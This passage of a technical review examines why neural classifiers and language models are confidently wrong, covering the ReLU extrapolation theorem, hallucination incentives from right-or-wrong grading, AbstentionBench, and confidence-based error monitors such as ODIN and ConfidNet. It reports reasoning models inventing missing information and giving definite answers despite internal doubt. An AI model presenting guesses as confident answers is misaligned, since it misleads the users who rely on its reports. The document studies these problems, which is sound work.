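This is 50% at $x = 0$ and about 88% at $x = 1$. Both figures are correct, so about 88% of the scans that measure 1 show pneumonia. At $x = 10$, the confidence is above 99.9999%, although no training example was near 10. That value is nine standard deviations from the centre of the infected group, so it is far more likely to come from a metal implant or a faulty scanner than from an extremely cloudy lung.

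The classifier is perfectly calibrated on its training distribution, so better calibration there would not help. Its formula for the probability of pneumonia assumes that the scan belongs to one of the two groups and that both bell curves keep their shape even at extreme values of $x$. At $x = 10$, the training data support neither assumption.

Real networks compute far more complicated functions, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of them behaves the same way. These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a corner. A network that combines ReLUs with weighted sums therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided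 regions. Inside each region, its raw scores are a linear function of the input $x$, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ has a row of slopes for each category and $a$ has a constant for each.

The proof follows an input $x$ as someone multiplies it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, each category's raw score changes at a constant rate. The category with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax exponentiates that lead. The theorem says that for almost every $x$, and for any $\varepsilon > 0$ however small, there is some $\alpha$ and some category $k$ for which

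$$\frac{\exp(f_k(\alpha x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f_j(\alpha x))} \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

Dividing the raw scores by a fixed temperature only delays this, because the lead still grows without limit.

The theorem requires that no region give two categories identical slopes, since neither score would then outgrow the other. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two categories tie. The most restrictive condition is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel brightness only runs from zero to one, so the theorem doesn't directly cover image classifiers. It applies even less to language models, whose inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed list and can't be multiplied by ever larger numbers.

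Hein and colleagues tested how much the limit on brightness helps. They scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident in some category. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They then forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range of brightness to make it a valid image again. Across four datasets, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images. This shows that the limit on brightness offers little protection, but because the researchers searched for bad cases, the results don't measure how often a camera would produce one.

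Some classifiers do not extrapolate this way. A radial basis function network scores an input by its distance from the training examples, and each example's influence fades to nothing as that distance grows. Hein and colleagues show that far from the data, such a network gives all $N$ categories nearly equal probability, so its confidence approaches $1/N$. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from the kind of function engineers choose. They mostly choose functions that extrapolate because those work well on ordinary images.

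### Why ordinary training does not correct it

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, which for a classifier is usually the cross-entropy. With $M$ training examples, this is

$$-\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log S_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where $S_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct category of example $i$. Every term in the sum concerns a training example. If the pneumonia program's confidence at $x = 10$ fell from 99.9999% to 50% and nothing else changed, the loss would stay exactly the same. Training therefore has no reason to prefer the more cautious program.

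The list of categories is a second obstacle because a standard classifier cannot answer "none of these", as with the photograph of the cat. The most it can do is spread its probability evenly, giving 10% to each of ten categories. But ordinary training never rewards an even spread, because each training example has exactly one correct category.

Training can also inflate confidence on familiar inputs. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, multiplying its raw scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss without changing any answers. For example, doubling $2x$ to $4x$ raises the confidence at $x = 1$ from 88% to 98%. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this effect using expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group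 size. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this error was lowest after about 60 of 200 passes through the training data. After that, accuracy improved only slightly while the calibration error grew. By the end of training, the network was nearly as confident about images it had been uncertain about at pass 60 as it was about the rest.

Hein and colleagues also tested whether the loss causes the overconfidence, by adding a second term that rewards even probabilities on images of noise. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell from 82% to 10%, the lowest possible value, while the error rate on ordinary test images stayed at 8.87%. Average confidence on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, fell from 80% to 33%. But average confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of other objects, stayed at 76%. Training can thus remove overconfidence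 on the kinds of unfamiliar input that developers supply examples of, and reduce it on some others. It did not reduce overconfidence on the photographs that most resembled the training data, which a deployed classifier is more likely to receive than noise.

### Early measurements on classifiers

The best-known early measurements come from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and recorded the top softmax value for each test image. The networks got 1.7%, 5.0% and 20.7% of the images wrong, and their average confidence in those wrong answers was 86%, 80% and 66%. When the researchers gave the digit classifier random noise, its average confidence was 91%, higher than on the real digits it misread. (These networks used a smooth relative of ReLU, so the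 theorem does not formally cover them.)

Anyone who took these figures as probabilities would be badly misled. Yet Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the scores tended to be lower on errors than on correct answers. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time for MNIST, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. Researchers call this percentage the AUROC, and an uninformative score would get 50%. The same comparison between digits and noise gave 90%. A confidence of 91% can therefore be a warning sign if the classifier usually gives real digits 99%.

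The confidence score is therefore wrong as a probability but still useful for ranking inputs, so it gives some warning of unfamiliar ones. Later methods such as ODIN widened the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The warning was weakest when the inputs changed only slightly. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and then ran it on blogs. Its average confidence on the blogs was 93%, and its scores separated blog text from newspaper text only 61% of the time. Blogs resemble newspapers fairly closely, though, so many of the confident labels may have been right.

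In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Google researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They then tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five levels of severity. The distortions did not change the correct labels, so this was covariate shift. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased, for every method the researchers used to estimate uncertainty.

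For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median calibration error across all the sets of distorted images was 12.7%, and on the worst quarter of them it was at least 28.8%. The standard repair is temperature scaling, in which engineers choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on held-out familiar data. It reduced the median to 4.9%, but the error on the worst quarter was still at least 18.0%. In a separate test on advertising data with some values randomly replaced, temperature scaling made the predicted probabilities worse. Averaging ten separately trained networks did best on the distorted images, with a median error of 3.7% and at least 11.0% on the worst quarter.

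The researchers also tested inputs that had no correct answer. With most methods, a digit classifier was highly confident when given letters. A classifier of newsgroup posts did better. With most methods, it was least confident on text from an entirely different source. The hardest test mixed DNA sequences from ten known kinds of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown kinds. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

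These experiments provide the strongest support for premise 2 as the introductions state it. As the shift grew, the networks made more errors, but their confidence fell too little to match. However, most of the shifts were artificial and the networks date from 2016 to 2019, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to a modern hospital system.

### Why language models guess

Overconfidence in language models needs another explanation, because the one for classifiers does not directly apply. A language model has no fixed list of categories, and it can produce the words "I don't know" as easily as any others.

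In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute confident errors partly to how developers train and grade language models. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. As an example, in May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

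Their account begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the model's error rate when one uses its probabilities to judge whether a statement is valid. The share of errors in the text it generates then satisfies

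$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never read it can do little better than chance at judging a proposed date, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes the second term tiny. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small as well. The bound on the error rate is then close to one.

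By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The share of items seen only once is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen, a method they trace to Alan Turing.

The model makes these errors *because* it is calibrated. It could avoid them by always answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text it learned from, and $\delta$ would be large. The model can still show its uncertainty at this stage. If it has no information about a birthday, for example, it can spread its probability over many dates. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

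The second half of their argument concerns this later training and the tests that guide it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test has 100 questions. Two models can each answer 60 of them correctly, and on each of the other 40 their best guess has a 30% chance of being right. One model abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 12 more right and scores 72, but gives 28 wrong answers. A developer who chooses between them by score will therefore choose the one that guesses.

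Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, which is 9 points at $t = 0.9$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9. The model that abstains still scores 60, and the model that guesses falls to $72 - 9 \times 28 = -180$. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining.

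The people who rate answers during training can create a similar incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A made-up answer stated confidently may then receive more reward than an admission of ignorance.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable, partly because they define hallucination differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof counts every mismatch as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know." OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. OpenAI's definition is more useful for safety because a model that abstains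 does not fail silently.

The argument about grading shows what the incentives favour but not how much overconfidence they cause. It also changes what premise 2 is about. The proof assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training data, and Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift only as a further source of error. A language model can therefore be confidently wrong about an obscure person's birthday even though questions about birthdays are ordinary.

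### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested whether models abstain when they should. The researchers gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Many leave out information needed to answer. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for the missing detail or pointed out the problem.

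Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a medical set. Model size made little difference, as versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with human judgments 88% of the time on a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

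Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where that training improves accuracy most. The models often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their intermediate steps. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made them worse at abstaining.

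This result fits the argument about grading, because reasoning training often rewards a model for reaching a correct final answer that a computer can check. Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct evidence in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Earlier stages increased abstention and the stage with automatically checked rewards then reduced it, so training after pretraining does not always push models towards guessing.

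The newest systems in the benchmark, such as OpenAI's o1 and a smaller model built from DeepSeek R1, are now several generations old, so the benchmark's percentages do not describe the frontier models of late 2026. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026) that confident falsehoods persist even in state-of-the-art models. This fits the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured the same year, though neither paper reports how often current frontier models abstain.

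### Calibration under shift in 2026

An unanswerable question may be familiar, so AbstentionBench does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity. Xie and colleagues come closer to measuring it. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, further on ARC-Easy, a set of easier multiple-choice science questions. They then tested it on three other sets: SciQ (more science questions), ARC-Challenge (harder science questions), and CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday life). For comparison, they also trained separate copies of the model on questions from two of these sets, one copy for each set.

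| Test questions | Accuracy after training on ARC-Easy | Calibration error after training on ARC-Easy | Calibration error after training on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4% | not reported |

The calibration error nearly quadruples under the shift from ARC-Easy to CommonsenseQA. If the error consists entirely of overconfidence, adding it to the accuracy gives the model's average confidence, which is about 99% on ARC-Easy and between 97% and 98% on CommonsenseQA. On that assumption, confidence fell by about two points while accuracy fell by 21.

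However, the last column of the table shows that the copy trained on ARC-Challenge itself had a calibration error of 17.2% there, almost as large as the 18.3% of the model trained only on ARC-Easy. So most of the error on ARC-Challenge came from the difficulty of the questions, and very little from their unfamiliarity. The model was close to certain about nearly everything, so its calibration looked good on easy questions and bad on hard ones.

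Distribution shift had a larger effect on a model that was better calibrated on familiar questions. Xie and colleagues developed a training method that keeps a model closer to the uncertainty it showed early in training. A copy trained this way on ARC-Challenge had a calibration error of 3.6% on that set, while a copy trained this way on ARC-Easy had an error of 9.3% on ARC-Challenge. That was still about half the ordinary model's error of 18.3%, but much of the method's calibration on familiar questions did not carry over. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* had found the same pattern in image classifiers seven years earlier.

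### Error rates, overconfidence and newer models

The evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause more errors is strong for image classifiers and weaker for language models. The model trained on ARC-Easy did about as well on SciQ, a dataset it had not trained on, probably because its pretraining covered similar science. Three things seem to predict a language model's errors better than how unusual the input looks: how difficult the question is, how rarely the relevant fact appears in the training text, and whether the question leaves something out. A developer who watched only for unusual-looking inputs would miss many of these errors.

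Both kinds of model can be overconfident, and this is better established than the link between overconfidence and unfamiliar inputs. Models are also overconfident on some familiar inputs, which strengthens the case for a confidence score but weakens the claim that unfamiliar inputs are what make one necessary.

Newer models have improved mainly by making fewer errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in all ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. Making fewer errors improves safety even if the remaining errors are just as confident. A model that is wrong 1% of the time instead of 10% produces a tenth as many silent failures, if people keep checking its work as carefully as before.

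There is also evidence that models have information about their errors that does not appear in their answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain. For such models, premise 2 holds for the text a user reads, but an engineer with access to the model's internal activity may be able to find a warning there.

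## What a confidence score is asked to detect, and how well it does

Premise 3 is that a confidence score can single out a model's errors, even on inputs that nobody foresaw. Papers often support it with results on out-of-distribution detection or calibration. Both differ from finding errors, and a score can do very well on one of the three and badly on the others.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and miscalibrated

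The X-ray software described earlier diagnoses the paler scan correctly and misdiagnoses an ordinary one. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would flag the pale scan and pass the ordinary one, while a perfect failure predictor would do the opposite. Calibration is a property of sets of answers, so it doesn't determine the confidence score for either scan.

A score can also be calibrated and flag nothing. Imagine a model that is right on 90% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and that gives every answer a confidence of 86%. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, its accuracy is

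$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

so it is perfectly calibrated. But any threshold up to 86% lets every answer through, and any higher threshold stops them all.

This model gets 90 of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 50 of 100 unfamiliar ones, so it is five times as likely to be wrong on an unfamiliar input. Adding a perfect out-of-distribution detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar inputs, which would catch 50 of the 140 errors but also flag 50 correct answers. The other 90 errors, all on familiar inputs, would remain silent failures.

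Now suppose that half of the inputs are unfamiliar. Accuracy falls to $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$, but the model still reports 86%, so it is no longer calibrated, even though only the mix of inputs has changed. A model that reported 90% on familiar inputs and 50% on unfamiliar ones would stay calibrated under any mix, as long as its accuracy within each group stayed the same. Its scores still would not show which 10% of its familiar answers were wrong.

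Safety depends more directly on failure prediction than on the other two abilities. In the earlier formula for harm averted, $n \times r \times a$, $r$ is the share of harmful errors that the score flags. Detecting unfamiliar inputs raises $r$ only to the extent that the model gets those inputs wrong. Calibration helps mainly with choosing a threshold. For example, a hospital that wants a second look at every diagnosis with more than a 5% chance of being wrong needs scores that it can read as probabilities.

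### Thresholds on the top softmax value

The simplest method, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, flags an input if its top softmax value is below a threshold. It needs no retraining.

To compare detectors, researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure what percentage of unfamiliar images also pass. An uninformative score would let through 95% of those too. Liang and colleagues tested the softmax threshold on a DenseNet, a common type of image network. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted 34.7% of patches cropped from TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of object. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, it accepted 95.4% of images of random noise, which is no better than chance.

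### ODIN

ODIN, published in 2017, uses the same trained network but changes the score in two ways. The first is to divide each raw score $f_i(x)$ by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax, which turns $S_i(x)$ into $S_i(x;T)$.

Liang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000 and found little further gain above about 100. Temperatures this high change which features of the raw scores matter. Suppose a network that sorts pictures into dogs, cats and trucks gives a photograph of a dog raw scores of 8, 6 and 0, because dogs look somewhat like cats and nothing like trucks. It gives an unfamiliar picture scores of 5, 2 and 2. At a temperature of one, the top softmax values are 0.881 for the dog and 0.909 for the unfamiliar picture, so a rising threshold would reject the dog first. At a temperature of 1,000, the values are 0.33444 and 0.33400, so it would reject the unfamiliar picture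 first.

An approximation for large $T$ explains the reversal. If $\hat{y}$ is the category with the highest raw score, then

$$S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \left[f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_i(x)\right]}$$

At a low temperature, the value depends mostly on the gap between the highest score and the second-highest, which is 2 for the dog and 3 for the other picture. At a high temperature, it depends on the sum of the gaps between the highest score and each of the others, which is 10 for the dog and 6 for the other picture. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have a larger average gap, and that their remaining scores are more spread out.

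This example also shows that a score can rank inputs correctly without being calibrated. ODIN's score ranks the two pictures correctly, but 0.33444 can't be read as the probability that the first picture is a dog. The example contradicts a remark by Corbière and colleagues that temperature scaling does not affect the ranking of confidence scores, which is true with two categories but can be false with three or more.

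ODIN's other change is to the image itself. It moves every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the top score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. To a first approximation, the step raises the logarithm of the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of these sensitivities. This sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so their scores rise more and the gap widens. ODIN then computes the score of the altered image and flags the original if that score is at or below the threshold. Too large a step makes detection worse because the approximation is no longer accurate.

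The results for DenseNet, in which lower figures are better, range from excellent to nearly useless.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted, softmax threshold | Wrongly accepted, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random (Gaussian) noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
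| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| 80 categories of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 categories | 84.1% | 81.1% |

ODIN does best on noise and worst on the 20 held-out categories, which come from the same collection of photographs as the training data. Cropped patches are easier to detect than resized pictures, probably because a patch shows only part of a scene, whereas CIFAR images show whole objects. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the datasets and found that detection tends to get harder as the unfamiliar images become more like the familiar ones. A deployed classifier is more likely to receive a new kind of object than random noise, so the last row may be the most relevant to safety.

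ODIN's error rate also depends on the network. On the test in the first row, it wrongly accepted 23.4% of the unfamiliar images with one version of Wide ResNet, another network type, and 36.7% with a smaller version. The 4.3% in the paper's abstract comes from the network on which ODIN performed best.

ODIN is also not designed to detect errors on familiar images. Liang and colleagues write that an image is easy to classify once the detector has accepted it, because one can simply run the original through the network. But their DenseNet misclassified 22.4% of ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, so a user would still have received many wrong answers even if ODIN had rejected every unfamiliar image.

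### A network that buys hints

ODIN reinterprets the output of a finished classifier. DeVries and Taylor instead trained the classifier to produce a separate confidence value. They compare training to an exam in which a student can ask for hints but loses marks for each one. A sensible student asks for hints only on difficult questions, so the number of hints shows how unsure the student was.

Their network has an extra branch that takes the same internal features as the classifier and outputs a number $c$ between zero and one. During training, the program mixes the network's probabilities $p$ with the correct answer $y$, which is one for the right category and zero for the others:

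$$p'_i = c\,p_i + (1-c)\,y_i$$

With $c = 1$ the network gets no help, and with $c = 0$ it gets the whole answer. Each image then contributes this loss:

$$-\log p'_{\text{correct}} - \lambda \log c$$

The second term is the penalty for using the hint. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an image for which the network gives the correct category a probability of only 10% has a loss of 2.30 without a hint. Setting $c$ to 0.5 raises that probability to 55% and lowers the loss to 0.94, including the penalty. If the network already gives the correct category a probability of 99%, the same hint raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.35. Training therefore pushes $c$ down on images the network is likely to get wrong and up on the rest. After training, the network gets no hints, and engineers use $c$ as the confidence score.

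In practice, this method needed several fixes. The value of $c$ often drifted to one for every image, so DeVries and Taylor adjusted the weight of the penalty for hints during training to keep the average penalty near a fixed value. The network also sometimes relied on hints instead of learning difficult distinctions, so they offered hints only half the time. A large network can also learn to classify every training image correctly, which leaves no errors to learn low confidence from, so they made the images harder by cropping, flipping and partly masking them.

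The test used a combined set of unfamiliar photographs, with a single threshold for all of them. For three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the softmax threshold wrongly accepted between 36% and 42% of these images, while the learned score wrongly accepted between 19% and 29%. With a version of ODIN's pixel step added, the learned score did better than ODIN in five of six comparisons. The exception was DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where the learned score accepted 16.2% of unfamiliar images and ODIN accepted 7.8%.

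DeVries and Taylor also tested a way to choose a threshold without any unfamiliar images, using familiar images that the network had misclassified as substitutes. This usually made detection a little worse. With DenseNet, the average of the two error rates (rejecting familiar images and accepting unfamiliar ones) rose from 10.9% to 12.7%, slightly above the softmax threshold's 11.8% under the same procedure. The substitution works as well as it does because misclassified and unfamiliar images tend to get similar scores in these tests, even though error and unfamiliarity are different things.

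### Predicting the errors themselves

Corbière and colleagues tried to predict errors directly. They argue that the top softmax value is poorly suited to this because it is by definition the largest probability, even when the answer is wrong. They prefer the probability the network gave to the *correct* category. If an image shows a 3 and the network gives 65% to 8 and 35% to 3, the usual score is 0.65 and theirs is 0.35.

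If this quantity is above one half, the answer must be right, since no other category can have more. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of categories, the answer must be wrong, because some other category has at least $1/K$. Between these values the answer may be right or wrong, but Corbière and colleagues found that the values for right and wrong answers overlapped very little on CIFAR-10.

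The probability that a classifier assigns to the correct category can't be computed in deployment, because the correct category is unknown. A second network, ConfidNet, therefore estimates it from the classifier's internal features, without changing the classifier's answers. The table shows, for each score, the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of right answers.

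| Test images | Top softmax value | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| House numbers | 31.3% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.5% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.9% | 63.0% |

ConfidNet improves on the softmax value every time, but by much less than the ideal score would. At this threshold it flags about 55% of errors on CIFAR-10 and 37% on CIFAR-100, so $r$ would be 0.55 and 0.37. Since it misses this many errors on ordinary test images from the same collections as the training data, there is little reason to expect better results on a shifted distribution.

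Accurate classifiers make few mistakes for a second network to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on images they had held back from the classifier, where the errors would be more realistic. ConfidNet did worse on most datasets as a result, because the held-back sets were small and contained too few errors.

### Testing on a third dataset

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and pixel step separately for each unfamiliar dataset, using 1,000 of its images, and tested on the rest. They report that the choice of tuning images appears to make little difference. But a developer who could collect 1,000 examples of the unfamiliar inputs a deployed model will meet would already have solved much of the problem.

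Shafaei and colleagues designed a test that removes this advantage. It uses one dataset as the familiar data, a second to tune the detector and a third to test it. For example, a researcher might tune a detector to separate digits from photographs of clothing, then test whether it can separate digits from letters. The team ran 308 combinations of datasets for each method and gave familiar and unfamiliar images equal weight, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

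The change mattered most for the most flexible method, a network trained directly to tell the first dataset from the second. It was nearly perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third because it had learned to tell the two datasets apart rather than to recognize unfamiliar images.

ODIN has only a few adjustable settings, so it has less opportunity to overfit in this way. It outperformed the other methods on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. Methods designed to measure uncertainty, including an average over five networks, were no more reliable than simpler ones. A better classifier did not always make a better detector. ResNet networks classified images more accurately than the older VGG networks, but the softmax threshold and ODIN both worked better with VGG on average.

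On small, simple images, comparing an input with its nearest training examples did about as well as any other method, but its accuracy fell towards chance on more complex images. Much early work on these detectors used only small images, which made the problem look easier than it is.

These results date from 2019, and networks have improved since, but the objection to the older test design still holds. Testing a detector on the same kind of input it was tuned on does not show that it can handle inputs nobody foresaw.

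### Counting the errors a monitor catches

A detector could pass this stricter test and still do little for safety, since the test counts unfamiliar images and not errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore propose a different target. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the scope is

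$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A monitor is a component that rejects unsafe outputs while the system is running. A model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly, and a good monitor should reject everything outside that scope and nothing inside it. A better classifier therefore needs fewer rejections. Tests of out-of-distribution detection don't account for this, because the images a monitor should reject are the same however well the classifier handles them.

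They illustrate the problem by brightening CIFAR-10 images. A network was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. There is no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar. Suppose images at factor 2 count as unfamiliar, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images is given 1,000 originals and 1,000 brightened ones. It would reject all the brightened images, discarding 804 right answers to catch 196 errors, and would miss the 63 errors on the originals. At factor 3 it would discard 552 right answers and catch 448 errors, so it becomes much more useful only because the classifier does worse.

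Guérin and colleagues tested whether such mismatches matter in practice by running six monitors on 54 combinations of network, familiar dataset and unfamiliar dataset. The unfamiliar images included new categories, distortions such as blur, and deliberate attacks. They concluded that very good detection of unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on this task does not show which one catches the most errors. Monitors worked better when the researchers first removed the training images that the classifier got wrong, so that the monitors did not learn to treat those images as safe.

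Other researchers have adopted this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for monitors, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. Dario and colleagues, who apply monitoring to vision-based aircraft landing, also describe unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error. They cite a monitor that checks whether an object detector's output is consistent over time, looking for implausible sizes, labels that suddenly change and objects that disappear. It does not need the model's own confidence.

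This is clearly the right standard for premise 3, but it does not solve the problem that Shafaei and colleagues raised. Guérin and colleagues say that errors are easy to count because researchers have labelled datasets. Somebody still has to choose those datasets and decide how much blur or how many new categories to include. A monitor that catches most errors caused by changes in blur and brightness may catch few of the errors caused by a new scanner.

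### Whether confidence can reveal unfamiliarity at all

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the more fundamental objection that better formulas and larger networks will not fix these detectors, because an ordinary classifier is not trained to distinguish its categories from everything else.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Telling a cat from a truck does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's internal representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. A detector that measured how far these representations were from those of the training data separated dogs from familiar images only 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. This failure matters for safety because a network with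 no category for dogs misclassifies every dog.

Scores based on the network's output have a different weakness, which is that they measure uncertainty about which label to choose. A familiar photograph that shows both a desk and a computer may have two reasonable labels, so low confidence is appropriate. Li and colleagues found that such scores separated photographs with several labels from unfamiliar ones only about 60% of the time. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, score thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

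Results were even worse in a language test. Li and colleagues used BART, a 2019 language model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, its uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another. These results are very poor for out-of-distribution detection but may be less alarming for safety. The first dataset, SNLI, poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may get many of its examples right, and a failure predictor should accept those.

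One remedy Li and colleagues tested was training a network to be uncertain on a large collection of extra images. This improved detection on most tests with new categories, but reduced accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10%. That trade-off could make a system less safe, because the model would make errors on inputs it could otherwise have handled.

Another remedy is to add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, presumably because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger networks with more training data did better, and the researchers recommend broad pretraining for anyone who has to use such a detector. Even their largest model, trained on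 images from across the internet, still had an error of over 5%, which they call irreducible.

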